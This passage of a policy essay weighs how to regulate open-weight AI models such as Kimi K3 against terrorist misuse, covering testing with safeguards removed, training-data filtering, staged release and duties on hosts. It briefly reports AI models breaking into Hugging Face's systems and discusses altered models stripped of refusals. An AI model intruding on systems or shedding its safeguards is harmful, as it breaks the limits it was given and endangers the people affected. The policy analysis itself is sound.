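The gap in general ability is shorter. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures it by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's score on a broad index. On 3 December, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out, but the figure grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model.

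Public benchmarks may make open models look closer to closed ones than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models trailed by four to six months on tests whose questions anyone can read, but by eight to ten months on private ones. The companies with the best closed models also have stronger ones they haven't released, and open models trail those by more than any of these figures.

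Suppose that on 1 January a law stops every closed service from giving a new and dangerous kind of help. If open models are four to seven months behind and nobody restricts them, a private copy could start giving the same help between May and August. AISI describes the gap as preparation time for people who defend computer networks, because they can use the best closed models to find and repair flaws first. Governments could use the same months to tighten controls on materials for biological weapons. They could do much less in that time about shootings and knife attacks.

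For conventional attacks, most of this delay has already passed. Boko Haram's units got useful advice from the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, and today's open models are far more capable. A rule that covered only closed models would therefore leave attackers an adequate alternative from the day it took effect. The rule would still be worth having, because many attackers use whatever chatbot is convenient, but its effect would shrink as open models became easier to use.

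The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing new models reportedly leaves out open models so far, according to The Next Web. This is a weakness because an open model's developer, unlike a closed model's, can't correct mistakes after release.

### The case for publishing

Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism has been one of the most vocal people warning about altered open models, but he wants to address the danger through better engineering, not by having developers stop publishing weights. He considers open models among the most valuable developments in the field and thinks the future of AI probably depends on them. They let countries and institutions that will never build a leading AI laboratory run capable systems on their own computers, under their own law.

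Privacy is a large part of the appeal of open models. A hospital can use one on patients' records, or a women's refuge on its case notes, without sending them to another company. The absence of logs protects terrorists, but it protects the far larger number of other users too. Users also keep control of their copy, because the developer can't change or withdraw it.

Open models are often much cheaper as well. AISI compared costs on cyber tasks that both an open and a closed model could always solve. At the developers' advertised prices, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents. The saving was smaller for GLM-5.2, which cost $6.12, compared with $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6. Competition helps keep prices down, because any company with enough chips can offer an open model, and dissatisfied customers can switch to another company that offers the same one.

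Independent researchers need the weights to study how a model works internally, and some of AISI's own safety research relies on them. Defenders also use open models. When OpenAI's models broke into part of Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 in its response. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web reported that Henry Papadatos of SaferAI called this overstated, because a criminal gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

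National independence has become harder to dismiss as a reason for using openly published models since June 2026, when the US government temporarily imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models. A foreign ministry that relies on an American service has to plan for losing it because of a decision in Washington, a risk it does not face with a model on its own servers.

The strongest argument for openness is that a new model may add little to what is already available. If someone can already find the information on the web or get it from older open models, blocking the next release won't stop them. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) counted more than 200,000 text-generating models on Hugging Face alone. Adding one more probably gives almost no extra help with conventional attacks.

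But if regulators compare each model only with the one before, many small increases in danger could add up to a large one without any model failing the test. California's SB 53 avoids this because its test is whether people could find similar information from a source other than an AI model. A regulator could use that fixed comparison to decide how dangerous a model is, then look at the models already available to decide whether restricting it would achieve anything.

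Defenders of openness can also point to the lack of documented disasters. Özcan and colleagues accept that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse, but warn against treating this as proof of safety. The warning is fair, because private use leaves few traces. Investigators learned about most known plots from chatbot histories, and they would not be able to count a terrorist who ran his own model and wiped the server.

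### Testing a model without its safeguards

Hadley wants developers to try to remove their own models' safeguards before publishing the weights, and to report the results. In July 2026 he knew of no major open release that had come with such a test. He thinks a competent team would need only a few weeks to find out whether a leading model's safeguards can be removed.

It would be more useful to measure what a model can do after its safeguards are removed, above all how much it could help someone make a mass-casualty weapon, than to pass or fail it on whether they can be removed. If testers can nearly always remove the safeguards, a rule that blocked every model that failed would amount to a ban on open models. Removing safeguards also sometimes makes a model worse at other things, and a copy that gives wrong answers is less of a threat than a capable one.

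The European Union's AI Act already requires part of this. It exempts developers of free and open-source models from some duties, including preparing technical documentation for regulators and for businesses that build on the models. These developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. K3 probably belongs in that class, because it has 2.8 trillion parameters and performs near the frontier. If so, Moonshot would have to carry out the full evaluation.

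This threshold is sensible for catastrophic weapons, because a student who publishes a small translation model does not need an evaluation team. It is less suited to conventional attacks, for which a smaller model may be good enough. According to Özcan and colleagues, the EU's code of practice puts more weight for open models on safeguards and documentation before release, and on warning those who build on the model, because developers can hardly monitor it afterwards.

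A government can test a foreign model without the developer's help only after the weights are public. To test it earlier, the government needs the developer to hand over the weights, and it can require this only if it has authority over the developer or its sales. Other governments would have to offer something in return, such as permission to sell to public bodies. Testing after release still has some value, because hosts and inference providers can use the results to identify which models need the most care.

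### Removing dangerous material from the training data

A developer could also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, so that removing the safeguards reveals less. Moonshot, for example, removed cyber-related material from K3.1 Pro's training data and exercises while keeping the model's general programming skills, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures.

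So the filtering lowered K3.1 Pro's score by about a tenth, and the model still did better than its predecessor. AISI found that it matched Mythos 5 on simulated networks, which also suggests that plenty of ability remained. This is not surprising, because someone who is very good at writing and repairing software can work out a lot about how to break it.

Filtering should work better for knowledge that few people need and comes from a small specialist literature, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous. It would do little to prevent conventional attacks, because planning one relies on ordinary knowledge of buildings, crowds and timetables. Removing that knowledge would also leave a model unable to help with harmless planning, such as for a school trip. Another developer might also restore some of the missing knowledge later. Hadley hopes for models in which refusal is so deeply built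 in that removing it would ruin them, but says no open-weight laboratory has convincingly demonstrated this in public.

K3.1 Pro is at least evidence that a Chinese developer will accept some loss of capability without an order from a Western regulator. Moonshot said it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Its announcement came about a week after China proposed export controls on hacking tools that use AI, and the proposal may have influenced the company. A foreign regulator could check the results by testing the finished model, but would have to rely on the company's account of what was in the training data.

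### Staged release

Özcan and colleagues propose that developers open a model in steps as they gather evidence that it is safe. A company might first offer the model only as a service, then give the weights to approved researchers, and then publish them if it has found nothing alarming. During the first step, the company would have logs of real attempts at misuse, which no laboratory test can fully reproduce.

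Moonshot already releases its models first as a service and then as published weights, though probably for commercial reasons. For both K3 and K3.1 Pro, the company's deadline for publishing the weights was eleven days after the service launched. That left seven working days for outside testing of K3, while the EU's code suggests at least 20 for most evaluations. Even one more month would have allowed the British and American testers to cover weapons and attack planning as well as hacking.

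A longer wait has drawbacks, however. If K3.1 Pro's weights had come out three months later, the model would have been about five months behind the best closed model on release instead of two, and some customers would have chosen a closed service in the meantime. Approved researchers could also leak the weights. A wait of two or three months is reasonable for the few models that advance what open models can do with biological or chemical weapons, but a fixed delay for every open model would be excessive.

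A foreign government can't set the timetable for a model's release, but it can use whatever notice it gets. Moonshot announced both publication dates for Kimi K3 in advance. Developers could agree with public testing institutes to give them 30 working days' notice, which would cost less than a formal licence and might be acceptable in both Beijing and California.

### Hosts and inference providers

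Once a model is public, a regulator can still act against companies that distribute or run it. Moonshot published K3 on Hugging Face, where the files take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). A law could require large hosts to remove copies that uploaders advertise as having no safeguards, or to limit access to verified researchers. Australia already expects hosts to set and enforce rules for uploaders.

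This would have affected both altered models in the benchmark, which were easy to find on ordinary sites. It would mostly hinder beginners. People who already have a copy would keep it, and others could share it through less cooperative websites. The rule would also not cover an unaltered model that answers dangerous questions.

Inference providers are in a stronger position with the largest models. It would take about 20 Nvidia H100s, widely used AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, just to hold K3, and hardly anyone has that many at home. Most people who want to use K3 will send their questions to a company that runs it, and that company has accounts and payments and can at least keep logs.

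A regulator could therefore give such a provider much the same duties as a chatbot company: to filter requests, act on warning signs and refer dangerous users to the police. The provider need not rely on the model's own safeguards, because it can filter requests with a separate model. The French company Mistral, for instance, has published a small model called Shieldstral that checks text and images against rules written in plain language.

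The main advantage of these duties is that they apply wherever the developer is. A European regulator can fine a provider in Frankfurt for how it runs a model developed in Beijing. But the duties become ineffective if the provider moves abroad. Hadley warns that somebody in a permissive country could run an altered version of a leading model as a service open to anyone with an account. People can run smaller models on a single rented server without an inference provider.

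### People who modify models

Regulating people who remove a model's safeguards and pass on the result is complicated because those who modify models range from hobbyists to large companies. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) calls them downstream developers and compares three approaches. Governments could regulate them directly, require the original developer to limit the risks of modification, or rely on voluntary guidance and ordinary liability law.

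Directly regulating people who modify models would let an authority intervene against a particular dangerous modification. It would also bring under the law a huge and varied group, most of whom do useful work such as adapting a model for medicine. Williams and colleagues would limit any duties to cases where a person's changes raise the risk to an unacceptable level and where regulating that person as well as the original developer would make a real difference.

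A workable test for this is hard to find. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. Williams and colleagues cite research in which adapting a model to improve its abilities typically used less than 1% of that computing power. A threshold of a third will therefore miss nearly all modifications, including harmful ones. A better rule would apply to anyone who knowingly distributes a model after removing its protection against helping with lethal attacks, however little computing power the removal took. Safety researchers would need an exception.

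Putting the duty on the original developer works well when customers modify a model through the developer's own service, because the company can refuse or test each change. Once the weights are published, the developer can rely only on its licence to control changes. Özcan and colleagues give the example of Chinese researchers who allegedly used Meta's open models for military purposes, which the licence forbade. If Meta could not enforce its terms in that case, Moonshot is unlikely to enforce its own against an anonymous user in another country.

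Williams and colleagues recommend starting with guidance, covering the risk of modification in any rules for original developers, and adding targeted duties for modifiers if those measures prove insufficient. This approach is reasonable for ordinary businesses, but it would not deter someone who alters a model to commit murder, and modifiers who publish under false names from abroad are hard to fine. The sites that host models would have to do much of the enforcement by removing these modifiers' uploads.

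### Barring publication

A ban on publication is the only one of these measures that could keep a capability out of private hands altogether. It also gives up all the benefits of making that model open, so the test for imposing one should be strict. A regulator might prohibit publication if the model, without its safeguards, gave accurate and substantial help towards a mass-casualty weapon, and people could not get that help from sources other than AI. The developer could still sell access to the model as a service. A ban is hard to defend for conventional attacks, because open models that can adequately help with them are already available.

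Even a well-designed bar has little effect if only one country adopts it. If only the United States did, Amazon could not publish a model like Ergo, but Moonshot could still publish the more capable K3.1 Pro. American businesses and researchers would then have a stronger reason to use Chinese models.

The United States could instead restrict Chinese models. Feng (2026), in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*, reported that K3 had started an argument there about whether to do so. The commentary *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026) objected that people everywhere else could still get the models, and that a ban could undo progress in safety talks with Beijing. The first objection is especially strong for terrorism, because a ban on use would bind law-abiding American companies but would not stop a plotter from downloading a copy from a foreign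 site.

American officials have considered milder measures, such as limits on government purchases and security warnings, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). They have also considered adding Chinese firms to the Entity List, which restricts American business with the companies on it. Stan (2026) reported in June, in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, that an official panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. These measures concern trade and espionage more than terrorism, and none of them would remove a model from the internet.

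### What can influence a developer abroad

Chips give the United States more influence over what Chinese companies can build. The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres limits their remote access to advanced American chips. Moonshot expects that the time between its major releases could double, and its next large model may not appear until 2027, according to Radar Digital's *US restrictions delay Z.ai and Moonshot AI models* (2026). That would lengthen the lag behind closed models. But the rule delays harmless and dangerous models alike, and gives Moonshot no reason to make its models safer.

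The EU's influence over foreign developers comes from its market. A foreign developer that offers a systemic-risk model there must appoint a representative in the EU, even if the model is open, so that officials have someone to deal with. The Commission can fine a developer or order it to withdraw a model, but a company that sells subscriptions to Europeans has much more to lose from this than one that only gives away weights, has no European income and ignores the Commission. Withdrawing a model from the market also does not erase the copies people already have.

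Unlike foreign governments, China can give Moonshot orders before it publishes a model. China's draft export controls of October 2026 would ban the export of AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools for finding software flaws, AsiaOne reports. But the draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases and offers simpler licences for open-source exports, according to another AsiaOne report, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. As drafted, the controls would probably not affect most open models. And the measures most relevant to open models concern cyberattacks, so they would not obviously restrict a model that was good at planning shootings.

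Beijing has reasons not to go much further. Xi Jinping has backed open weights and, in July, promised AI cooperation with countries in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia through a new international organisation, according to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026). Models that anyone can run help China build good relations with those countries. The Stanford researcher Graham Webster has noted that China's existing rules are aimed more at political content and social stability than at catastrophic misuse.

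China has no interest in helping terrorists, though, so a narrow agreement may be possible where a broad one is not. The two governments could each require developers to test whether a model helps with biological or chemical weapons before publishing its weights, and to delay publication if it does. Each could check the other's compliance by testing the published models, without inspecting laboratories. The agreement would cover most of the companies that can currently build models near the frontier, because few of them are outside the United States and China.

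### The invented case after the ban

The man in the invented case finished his planning with an open-weight model on a rented server. He managed the server himself, so the model was probably much smaller than K3.

Testing whether users could remove the safeguards would have warned the developer and the regulator about that model. The test would have changed his plans only if it had led to a restriction, and even then he could have chosen an older model. Removing dangerous material from the training data might have denied him some technical detail about weapons, but the model could still have discussed the place he meant to attack, and he had already got some help from the chatbot. A staged release would have mattered only if he had needed a model that nobody had published yet.

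Duties on hosts might have slowed him down. If he wanted a copy that someone had already altered, and the main sites had removed such copies, he would have had to search elsewhere or alter one himself. That might have taken a technically able man an afternoon. Someone less able might have gone back to a hosted service, where monitoring could have caught him again. If he downloaded an unaltered copy, the host would have had no reason to stop him.

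Duties on inference providers would not have applied, because the attacker ran the model himself. If he had also removed its safeguards himself, a law against doing so would have made him an offender before the attack, but the police could have used it only if they knew about him. It would have made no difference to him if the developer had been in China, except that a regulator outside China would have found it harder to order the tests or delays.

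Only a ban on publishing the model could have kept it from him. For a conventional attack, the ban would have had to come years earlier and cover every model good enough to help. If he had been trying to make a biological weapon, a ban on publishing the most capable models might still have come in time.
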